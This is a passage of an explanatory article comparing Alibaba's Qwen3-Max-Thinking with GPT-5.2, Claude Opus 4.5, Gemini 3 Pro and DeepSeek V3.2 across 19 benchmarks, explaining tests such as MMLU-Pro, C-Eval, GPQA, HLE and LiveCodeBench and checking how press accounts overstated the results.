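# Qwen3-Max-Thinking's results on 19 benchmarks against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

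## What did Alibaba release, and what does its table say?

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January 2026 as its flagship large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text and writes replies to users. Qwen is the name of both Alibaba's family of such models and the team that builds them. The family is best known for models that anyone may download and alter. Song, in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*, cites figures from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, of more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives and more than a billion total downloads. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is not downloadable; Alibaba sells access to it and keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, private. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported in November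 that Alibaba had moved on to Qwen4-Max, another closed model.

When Qwen3-Max-Thinking was released, Alibaba Cloud published a table of scores on 19 tests for the model and four rivals. Three of the rivals are American models whose weights are not public: GPT-5.2-Thinking from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Pro from Google. The fourth is DeepSeek V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Alibaba described its model's performance as "comparable to leading models" and named the three American ones, but according to some press accounts, it beat them.

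### Benchmarks, scores and reasoning models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that different models can be compared. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. For example, a score of 87.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, means that the model answered about 87 of every 100 questions correctly. Differences between these scores are measured in percentage points, or points for short.

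Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 92.8 on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that are easy for current models, is the lowest of the five models' scores. Its 30.2 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set of expert questions, is only about seven points below the best. Some scores also aren't the share of correct answers. Arena-Hard v2 consists of open-ended requests with no answer key, so a second language model, the model judge, compares each reply with one from a baseline model. The score reflects how often the judge picks the tested model's reply.

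Test conditions also affect scores. A model usually does better if it is allowed to search the web, run code, write at greater length or try the same question several times. The harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and collects its answers, matters too. Two scores under the same benchmark name can therefore come from rather different tests.

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives a final answer. Developers train models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. Alibaba says that it first fine-tuned Qwen3-Max-Thinking to use tools, then trained it further on varied tasks with feedback from fixed rules and from other models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list*, the official catalogue as of 16 February 2026, gives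 a limit of 81,920 tokens for the working behind each answer, plus another 32,768 for the answer itself. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the working can run to roughly 60,000 English words.

### The model, its size and its price

Programmers can call the model as qwen3-max-2026-01-23 through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. That name also covers a faster mode that doesn't write out its reasoning; only the thinking mode is Qwen3-Max-Thinking. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, describes the thinking mode as suited to work where accuracy matters and the faster mode as suited to routine prompts. In thinking mode, the model can search the web, extract web page content and run code while reasoning. It uses these tools automatically, whereas users of earlier versions had to select them beforehand.

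Qwen3-Max-Thinking reads and writes only text, according to *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), a report from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 262,144 tokens.

Alibaba is not quite consistent about the model's size. Alibaba Cloud's news announcement gives it over 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), while the catalogue has a general note that the company does not disclose the sizes of its commercial models. The trillion figure goes back to *Qwen3-Max*, an Alibaba Cloud blog post of September 2025 about the underlying model. That post also gives the amount of training text, 36 trillion tokens, and describes the model as a mixture of experts. Only some parts of such a network work on any given token, so running it takes less computation than its total size would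 suggest. Nobody outside Alibaba can check these numbers without the weights.

Outside mainland China, Qwen3-Max-Thinking starts at $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, rising with input length to $3 and $15 for the longest requests. Customers in mainland China pay far less, about $0.36 and $1.43 at the lowest tier. VentureBeat, an American technology outlet, compared the international price with rivals' prices by adding the cost of a million input tokens to that of a million output tokens. The total is $7.20 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, $14 for Gemini 3 Pro, $15.75 for GPT-5.2 and $30 for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's comparable model costs $0.70. Alibaba charges an extra $10 per thousand web searches.

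These prices are per token, so the total cost also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Artificial Analysis counted 86 million output tokens when it ran Qwen3-Max-Thinking through its test suite, up from 30 million for the previous version. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, used 89 million, and GLM-4.7 used 167 million.

### The Preview version and its perfect scores

An earlier and weaker model than Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 100% on two American mathematics contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Articles about Qwen3-Max-Thinking often credit it with those results by mistake.

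In its September 2025 post, Alibaba mentioned a reasoning variant of Qwen3-Max that was "still under active training". It scored 100% on AIME 25 and HMMT using a code interpreter and what Alibaba calls parallel test-time compute, which generally means that a model attempts each problem several times and some procedure selects one answer. Artificial Analysis dates the release of a public version, the Preview, to 3 November 2025. ToolNavs' *Qwen releases early preview of Qwen3-Max-Thinking* reports that the Qwen team presented the Preview as an intermediate checkpoint, a snapshot of a model partway through its training, and repeated the perfect scores with the same two conditions.

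Independent testers reported lower scores for the Preview than Alibaba did. *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)*, a page by the model vendor Opper that collects independent scores, lists it at 82% on AIME 2025. Much of the difference is probably because third-party leaderboards normally test every model under one fixed setting, without the extra tools and attempts.

The January release is clearly better than the Preview. On Artificial Analysis's composite index, which has its own scale, it scored 40, up from 32. Its HLE score doubled to 26%, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 54% to 71%. But the perfect contest scores do not appear in Alibaba's new table, which has no AIME row and lists the model at 98.0 and 94.7 in its two HMMT rows.

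The confusion comes from the name. Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* reported the early results under the name Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which Alibaba then gave to the January model. By 12 February 2026, *Qwen3-Max-Thinking* (2026), a guide by the marketing firm Digital Applied, listed "100% on AIME25" among the new release's achievements. *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), instead credits the perfect scores to an "early preview version".

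### The January table

The table below is Alibaba's full January table, with a short description of each test and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's rank added. A dash marks a cell that Alibaba left empty.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2-Thinking (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 4th |
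| MMLU-Redux | An older, easier exam set with its errors corrected | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 5th |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 1st |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 82.4 | 87.4 | 3rd |
| HLE | Expert questions from many fields, without tools | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 4th |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming-contest problems | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 3rd |
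| HMMT Feb 25 | Mathematics contest, February 2025 | 99.4 | – | 97.5 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 2nd of 4 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | Mathematics contest, November 2025 | – | – | 93.3 | 90.2 | 94.7 | 1st of 3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad-style mathematics with short answers | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 3rd |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software projects | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 | 4th |
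| HLE with tools | The HLE questions, with tools such as web search | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 49.8 | 1st |
| IFBench | Obeying precise instructions about form and content | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 70.9 | 2nd |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping track of a conversation over several turns | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 2nd |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Open-ended requests, graded by a model judge | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 66.5 | 90.2 | 1st |
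| Tau² Bench | Customer service with tools and company rules | 80.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 3rd |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 67.7 | 3rd |
| Vita Bench | Everyday errands such as food orders and travel bookings | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 40.9 | 4th |
| Deep Planning | Long plans that must satisfy many constraints | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 28.7 | 3rd |
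| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 4th |

Every Qwen3-Max-Thinking score here comes from standard mode, the model's ordinary way of answering with reasoning on. Alibaba also has a heavy mode, which uses much more computation on each question, and reported that mode's higher scores in a separate paragraph of the launch post. The news announcement lists the OpenAI model as "GPT-5.2-Thinking-xhigh", where "xhigh" is the extra-high setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The table's column heading leaves out "xhigh".

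Three cells in the table are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 has no score on either HMMT contest, and GPT-5.2 has none on HMMT Nov 25. Qwen3-Max-Thinking therefore ranks first of only three models on HMMT Nov 25, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and second of four on HMMT Feb 25.

### Counting the rows

Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranks first on four of the 19 rows (C-Eval, HMMT Nov 25, HLE with tools and Arena-Hard v2), second on three, third on six, fourth on five and last on one, MMLU-Redux. It ranks first or second on all three rows that Alibaba files under instruction following and alignment (IFBench, MultiChallenge and Arena-Hard v2), but third or lower on the four tool-use rows, from Tau² Bench to Deep Planning.

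A rank among five models doesn't show which of them Qwen3-Max-Thinking beat, so the next table compares it with one rival at a time, on the rows where both have a score. The average gap is the mean difference in points, and a minus sign means that Qwen3-Max-Thinking is behind.

| Rival | Shared rows | Qwen ahead | Qwen behind | Average gap | Largest lead | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
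| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 18 | 7 | 11 | −1.0 | 9.6 (Arena-Hard v2) | 15.9 (Deep Planning) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 7 | 10 | −0.4 | 13.5 (Arena-Hard v2) | 15.4 (Vita Bench) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 8 | 11 | −1.3 | 8.5 (Arena-Hard v2) | 10.7 (Vita Bench) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 17 | 2 | +5.7 | 23.7 (Arena-Hard v2) | 3.2 (Vita Bench) |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking loses to each of the three American models on more benchmarks than it wins, and the gap between losses and wins is similar for all three. It beats DeepSeek V3.2 on every benchmark except MMLU-Redux and Vita Bench.

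An average over such different tests is a crude measure, and one row strongly affects it. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's largest lead over each rival is on Arena-Hard v2, where another model's preferences determine the score. Without that row, its average deficit grows to 1.6 points against GPT-5.2, 1.3 against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.9 against Gemini 3 Pro.

Counting wins gives a lead of a fraction of a point the same weight as a lead of ten. Four of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's eight wins over Gemini 3 Pro, on C-Eval, HMMT Feb 25, IMO-AnswerBench and IFBench, are by 0.6 points or less. Two of its losses to Gemini 3 Pro, on SWE-bench Verified and MultiChallenge, are by 0.9. The closest result in the table is on IMO-AnswerBench, where Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.0. Every gap with GPT-5.2 is more than a point.

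### "Comparable", or better?

Alibaba did not define "comparable". The best evidence for the claim is that the first places are spread across several models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each lead on five benchmarks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking on four and DeepSeek V3.2 on none. The American models also trail one another by wide margins on some benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro is 21.3 points behind GPT-5.2 on Deep Planning, and GPT-5.2 is 18.1 behind Claude Opus 4.5 on Vita Bench. Qwen3-Max-Thinking averages about a point below each of the three, so it is plausibly in the same class.

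However, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is behind all three on most of the rows they share, and someone who needs a model for one kind of work will care little about the average. For a developer who wants an agent to run the kind of errands Vita Bench tests, scores of 40.9 and 56.3 are not comparable. "Comparable overall, and somewhat behind" would describe the table better than "comparable" alone.

Alibaba used bolder wording in its news announcement than in its technical post. In the announcement, it claimed "leading performance competitive with" the rivals. In the post, it claimed that heavy mode's extra computation takes the model past Gemini 3 Pro on key reasoning benchmarks, but in the announcement it claimed that heavy mode lets the model surpass "other leading models".

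Press accounts went further. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the model outperforms rivals like GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro "across multiple benchmarks". This is true, since it leads GPT-5.2 on seven rows and Gemini 3 Pro on eight, but the claim gives little hint that it trails each of them on eleven. VentureBeat concluded that the gap with Western labs seemed to have closed, and chose examples that fit that conclusion. It noted that the model edged out Gemini 3 Pro on HMMT Feb 25, 98.0 to 97.5, but left out GPT-5.2's 99.4. It also presented the 90.2 on Arena-Hard v2 as a coding result, although Alibaba lists that benchmark under instruction following and alignment. Its main example, the model's lead on HLE with tools, is correct. The model scored 49.8 there, against 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.5 for GPT-5.2.

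Song and 量子位 both gave a different score for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in that last comparison, 58.3, beside the same 45.8 and 45.5 for its rivals. Neither mentions that the 58.3 is a heavy-mode score, while the rivals' figures come from the January table. Citing Alibaba Cloud's account on the messaging service WeChat, Deep News reported "new global records" on GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench in *Alibaba Officially Launches! Qwen's Most Powerful Model Has Arrived*, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking is third on all three in the January table.

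## Does it know as much as its rivals?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking appears to know slightly less than the three American models. Five of the 19 benchmarks test knowledge and science without tools, so a model must rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out from that. On those five, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is on average 3.7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, 2.2 behind GPT-5.2 and 1.1 behind Claude Opus 4.5. Each gap is more than twice the average gap to the same rival across the whole January table. DeepSeek V3.2 trails Qwen3-Max-Thinking by an average of 2.0 points on the same five benchmarks.

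| Test | First published | Questions | Answer format | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | Up to ten options | 85.7 | 89.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −4.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 2024 | 5,700 | Four options | 92.8 | 95.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −3.1 |
| C-Eval | 2023 | 13,948 | Four options | 93.7 | 93.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +0.3 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 448 | Four options | 87.4 | 92.4 (GPT-5.2) | −5.0 |
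| HLE | 2025 | 2,500 | Mostly short written answers | 30.2 | 37.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −7.3 |

### MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Redux

Both tests are revisions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. MMLU was the standard test of general knowledge until about 2024, when most leading models scored 86% or 87%, too close to show which was better.

In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder version of MMLU. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science-education website, a collection of questions on applying theorems and a set of college science exams. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options. Most questions have ten options, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in ten, compared with one in four on MMLU. Human experts checked the answers, dropped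 unusable questions and found more than 2,000 cases in which an option marked wrong was right.

One algebra question in MMLU-Pro asks for the "characteristic" of the even integers, which is the smallest number of copies of any even integer that add up to zero. No such number exists, so the answer is 0 by convention. A program grades the model's reply by searching it for the words "answer is" followed by a letter.

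Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 85.7% on MMLU-Pro, fourth among the five models in the January table. Gemini 3 Pro scores 89.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 89.5%, GPT-5.2 87.4% and DeepSeek V3.2 85.0%. GPT-4o, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 72.6%. When they tried 24 wordings of the prompt on the 2024 models, scores moved by about two points. A difference in prompts could therefore explain Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gaps with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, but probably not those with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

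MMLU-Redux is an audit of MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. After adjusting for subject size, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, including one that involved sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In formal logic, one answer key listed (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct but the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

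Faults like these can change rankings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions, but joint first once Gema and colleagues removed the faulty ones. The original paper marked errors without replacing the answers, so users of MMLU-Redux have to leave out the bad questions or correct them. The scores of 93 to 96 in the January table suggest that Alibaba did one or the other, since a model graded against the faulty answers would be unlikely to score much above 91.

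Qwen3-Max-Thinking is last on MMLU-Redux, 1.7 points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.1 behind Gemini 3 Pro. These gaps are large relative to the small share of questions that each model gets wrong. Qwen3-Max-Thinking misses 7.2% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro misses 4.1%, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking makes about seven errors for every four that Gemini 3 Pro makes.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a strong reasoning model, but it may have come last on the easiest of the English exams because that exam mostly tests knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that most MMLU questions depend on knowledge, and that most models did better on them when they answered immediately than when they reasoned first. A model that was trained on less text, or retained less of it, can't make up for that by reasoning longer. Gema and colleagues also noted that MMLU has a Western bias, and that its law and accounting questions assume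 American rules. That might hurt a Chinese model, though DeepSeek V3.2 is also Chinese and scored 94.5.

### Why does it lead on the Chinese exam?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes first on only one of the five tests, C-Eval, which is also the only one in Chinese. The model scored 93.7, against 93.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 92.9 for DeepSeek V3.2, 92.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.5 for GPT-5.2.

Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL*, collected 13,948 questions in 52 subjects at four levels: middle school, high school, college and professional. Many of the subjects are ones that a translated American exam would miss, such as Mao Zedong Thought, modern Chinese history and the qualifying exams for Chinese civil servants, lawyers and tour guides. Others are the same everywhere. A college economics question asks what follows when the Lorenz curve, a graph of how income is spread across a population, bulges further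 towards the horizontal axis. (The Gini coefficient rises, and income is less equal.)

When this Chinese exam came out as a benchmark in 2023, the American model GPT-4 scored 66.4%, and no other model scored above 60%. The models that Chinese institutions had built specifically for Chinese scored 44% or less.

The simplest explanation for this lead is that Alibaba trained its model on more Chinese text. Nobody outside the company can check this directly, but Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the February 2026 announcement of a newer model, provides indirect evidence. It reports scores for several base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained to act as assistants or to reason. The base version of Qwen3.5 scored 91.8 on C-Eval, and the finished model scored 93.0. The later training therefore added only 1.2 points on C-Eval, compared with 12 on MMLU-Pro and 34 on GPQA. This suggests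 that a model's C-Eval score depends almost entirely on the text used in its initial training. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-Max-Thinking's base model, but there is little reason to expect a different pattern.

Other Chinese models also do well on C-Eval. DeepSeek V3.2 is third, ahead of two of the American models, though it is fourth or fifth on the other four tests. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 94.0 in the February table and took first place from Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's advantage doesn't extend to foreign languages in general. On MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, it scored 84.4, while all three American models scored 89.5 or more.

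Still, training on Chinese text cannot fully explain the scores. Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.3 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking, or about 37 of the 12,342 questions in C-Eval's test portion, and it beats Qwen3.5, Alibaba's newer model. The gap between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and GPT-5.2 is larger, at 3.2 points.

Because the questions are old, a model may also have been trained on them and their answers, and could then repeat the answers without having learned the subject. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding national exams, which circulate widely online. They used mock exams and small local ones instead, mostly from PDF and Word files, which are harder for programs that collect web text to read. They also kept the answers to the test portion private, so developers had to submit their model's answers to a website, which returned a score.

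These precautions have probably become less effective with time. The mock exams were already on the public internet, C-Eval (2023) offers the questions as a direct download, and developers have become much better at extracting text from PDF files. But every developer, including Google, could have collected the same material, and there is no evidence that Alibaba's model was trained on more of it than the others were. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking had memorised the exam and its rivals had not, its lead over Gemini 3 Pro would probably be larger. New questions from this year's Chinese mock exams would now be a better test of Chinese knowledge than C-Eval.

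Most likely, Chinese developers gain a few points on C-Eval from the text they train on, and Google has found enough Chinese text to keep up. The scores are good evidence that Qwen3-Max-Thinking is among the best models for Chinese academic knowledge, but weak evidence that it is the best.

### Graduate-level science

GPQA stands for "Google-proof question answering". David Rein and colleagues at New York University introduced it in 2023 as a test that skilled people could not pass by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), capable and motivated people from outside the field got only 34% of them right, compared with the 25% that guessing would give. The specialists' assessments implied that about 74% of the questions had an objectively correct answer.

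In one biology question, a researcher injects sperm from one species into the egg of another species with the same number of chromosomes. The task is to identify the main reason the resulting embryo would die. The correct answer is that the two species' genes interact badly. Another option, that the sperm can't bind to the egg, is tempting but wrong because the injection makes binding unnecessary.

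Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which specialists agreed and most outsiders failed. Alibaba labels its row only "GPQA", but almost certainly used the same subset. That would explain how models can score above 90 even though a quarter of the questions in the full set were in doubt.

On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 87.4, well behind GPT-5.2 at 92.4 and Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9. The five-point gap to GPT-5.2 is about ten questions. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is less than one question, so the two are level. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82.4. Heavy mode raises Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score to 92.8.

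Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads DeepSeek V3.2 by about five points on GPQA and HLE and by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, but trails it on MMLU-Redux. Its advantage grows as the questions demand more reasoning. This fits the explanation that the model is weaker at recalling facts, at least in English, than at reasoning with them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, models were passing most academic tests, so the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI set out to build a test that models would fail. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a first version with 3,000 questions, which the organisers later cut to 2,500. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published the final paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in *Nature* three days after Alibaba released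 Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. According to Scale Labs, a $500,000 prize pool offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 14% of the questions require the model to understand an image, and 24% are multiple choice. Subjects range from ancient Palmyrene inscriptions to bird anatomy. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

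Most questions require a written answer rather than a multiple-choice letter, so Scale AI uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to decide whether each reply matches the reference answer. Scale AI warns that another judge might decide borderline cases differently, such as whether a number is precise enough.

Of the five tests, HLE has the widest gaps between models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 30.2, which is 7.3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro and 5.3 behind GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 is barely ahead of it at 30.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 is last at 25.1. When the models can use tools, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads.

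The organisers' selection method made errors more likely. They removed any question that an AI model could answer during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. That kept the exam hard, but a question with a wrong reference answer easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Staff at Alibaba, including members of the Qwen team, checked the whole exam for such errors in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists judged every question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the project's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 form a separate "uncertain" group, because settling them would take rarer expertise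 or because the specialists disagreed.

Many of the revisions affect only the written explanation that comes with an answer, which isn't scored, so they don't show that three-quarters of HLE's answers were wrong. Wrong answers were still common, though. One question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. The reference answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences between computer operations. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a good model would have given that answer and lost the point.

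Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections, with five attempts at each question. Their results table covers only seven of the models, each of which gained about 8 to 12 points. On the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had one of the smaller gains and still scored below all three American models.

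The same experiment is also a second measurement of the original exam:

| Model | HLE, January table | HLE, text-only rerun | Calibration error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 40.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 55 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 30.0 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 56 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 tie in the rerun, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over both grows to more than ten points. Zhai and colleagues list GPT-5.2 as "High", which may be a lower reasoning setting than the one used for its January score. Alibaba also ran this test, so it is a consistency check rather than an independent replication.

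The last column measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Each model had to state its confidence in every answer, and the calibration error is large when confidence and accuracy are far apart. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has the largest error of the five, at 66. If a model stated the same confidence every time, its calibration error would roughly be that confidence minus its accuracy. On this simplification, Qwen3-Max-Thinking stated about 96% confidence in its answers, but only 30% were right. Gemini 3 Pro was equally confident but right more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy as Qwen3-Max-Thinking but stated about 85% confidence. Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from flaws in the exam, and every model's calibration error fell after the corrections. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's was still the largest, at 57.

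### Where the best models stand in late 2026

Most of these tests no longer separate the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its composite index on 4 September because models scored so close to the maximum that the remaining differences were barely informative. The nine tests in the firm's current methodology include neither MMLU-Pro nor the original HLE.

HLE's makers have issued a corrected version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it on 27 October. The firm gives each model one attempt per question, without tools, and a language model checks whether the answer matches the reference. HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth of the firm's updated index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's best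 entry, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. The index combines nine tests, most of them of office work, coding and science, so its scores can't be compared with the HLE scores from January.

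## Is it better at mathematics and programming?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is about level with the three American models in mathematics but behind the best of them in programming, where it trails most on repairing existing software. It comes first on only one of the five benchmarks in the January table that test these skills, a mathematics contest on which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have no scores. In standard mode, it is third on both LiveCodeBench and IMO-AnswerBench, and the reports that put it first rely on heavy mode.

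| Benchmark | Problems | What counts as correct | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Best rival | Gap in points | Gap in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | A program that passes every hidden test | 85.9 | 90.7 (Gemini 3 Pro) | −4.8 | 51 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | 30 | The right final answer | 98.0 | 99.4 (GPT-5.2) | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | 30 | The right final answer | 94.7 | 93.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) | +1.4 | 0.4 |
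| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | The right final answer | 83.9 | 86.3 (GPT-5.2) | −2.4 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | A code change that passes the project's tests | 75.3 | 80.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | −5.6 | 28 |

A gap can be smaller than one problem because testers often run a model several times on the same problems and average the results.

Alibaba Cloud added notes on test conditions to some rows of the January table, but not to these five. It is therefore unclear how many runs the company averaged, which harness it used for SWE-bench Verified, or whether it used all of LiveCodeBench's problems. Alibaba may or may not have followed the procedures published by the benchmarks' makers.

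### Programming contests

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collects problems from regular programming contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a problem with a few sample inputs and outputs, then writes a program to solve it. The grader runs the program on hidden tests, about 17 per problem in the original release, and gives credit only if it passes all of them. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems that the model solves with a single program.

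One easy problem in the LiveCodeBench dataset, "Short Sort", comes from an August 2023 Codeforces contest. Three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row in some order. The program must print YES if swapping at most one pair of cards can produce abc, and NO if it can't. The order abc needs no swap, while acb, bac and cba each have one card in the right place and need the other two swapped. In bca and cab, no card is in the right place, and one swap can't move all three. A correct program can count the cards in the right place and print NO if there are none. A sample test contains all six orders, and the correct output is four YESes and two NOs.

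Most of the problems are harder than this, but Jain and colleagues left out the hardest contests. They took AtCoder problems only from its beginner rounds and Codeforces problems only from its two easiest divisions, because the models of 2024 failed nearly everything above that level. They also dropped problems with more than one correct output. LeetCode keeps its tests private, so the team used GPT-4-Turbo to help write programs that generate test inputs. A faulty solution might occasionally pass these tests when it would have failed LeetCode's own.

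The benchmark has grown since then. Version 6, which Alibaba used, has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 85.9, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 90.7 and GPT-5.2 at 87.7. On the full set of problems, it would have solved about 19 fewer than GPT-5.2 and 12 more than Claude Opus 4.5. Both counts would be smaller if Alibaba used only the more recent problems, as the benchmark's design allows.

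### Mathematics contests

HMMT is a contest for high-school students that began in 1998 and takes place each November and February. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper that catalogues benchmarks, lists 30 problems for each of the two sets Alibaba used.

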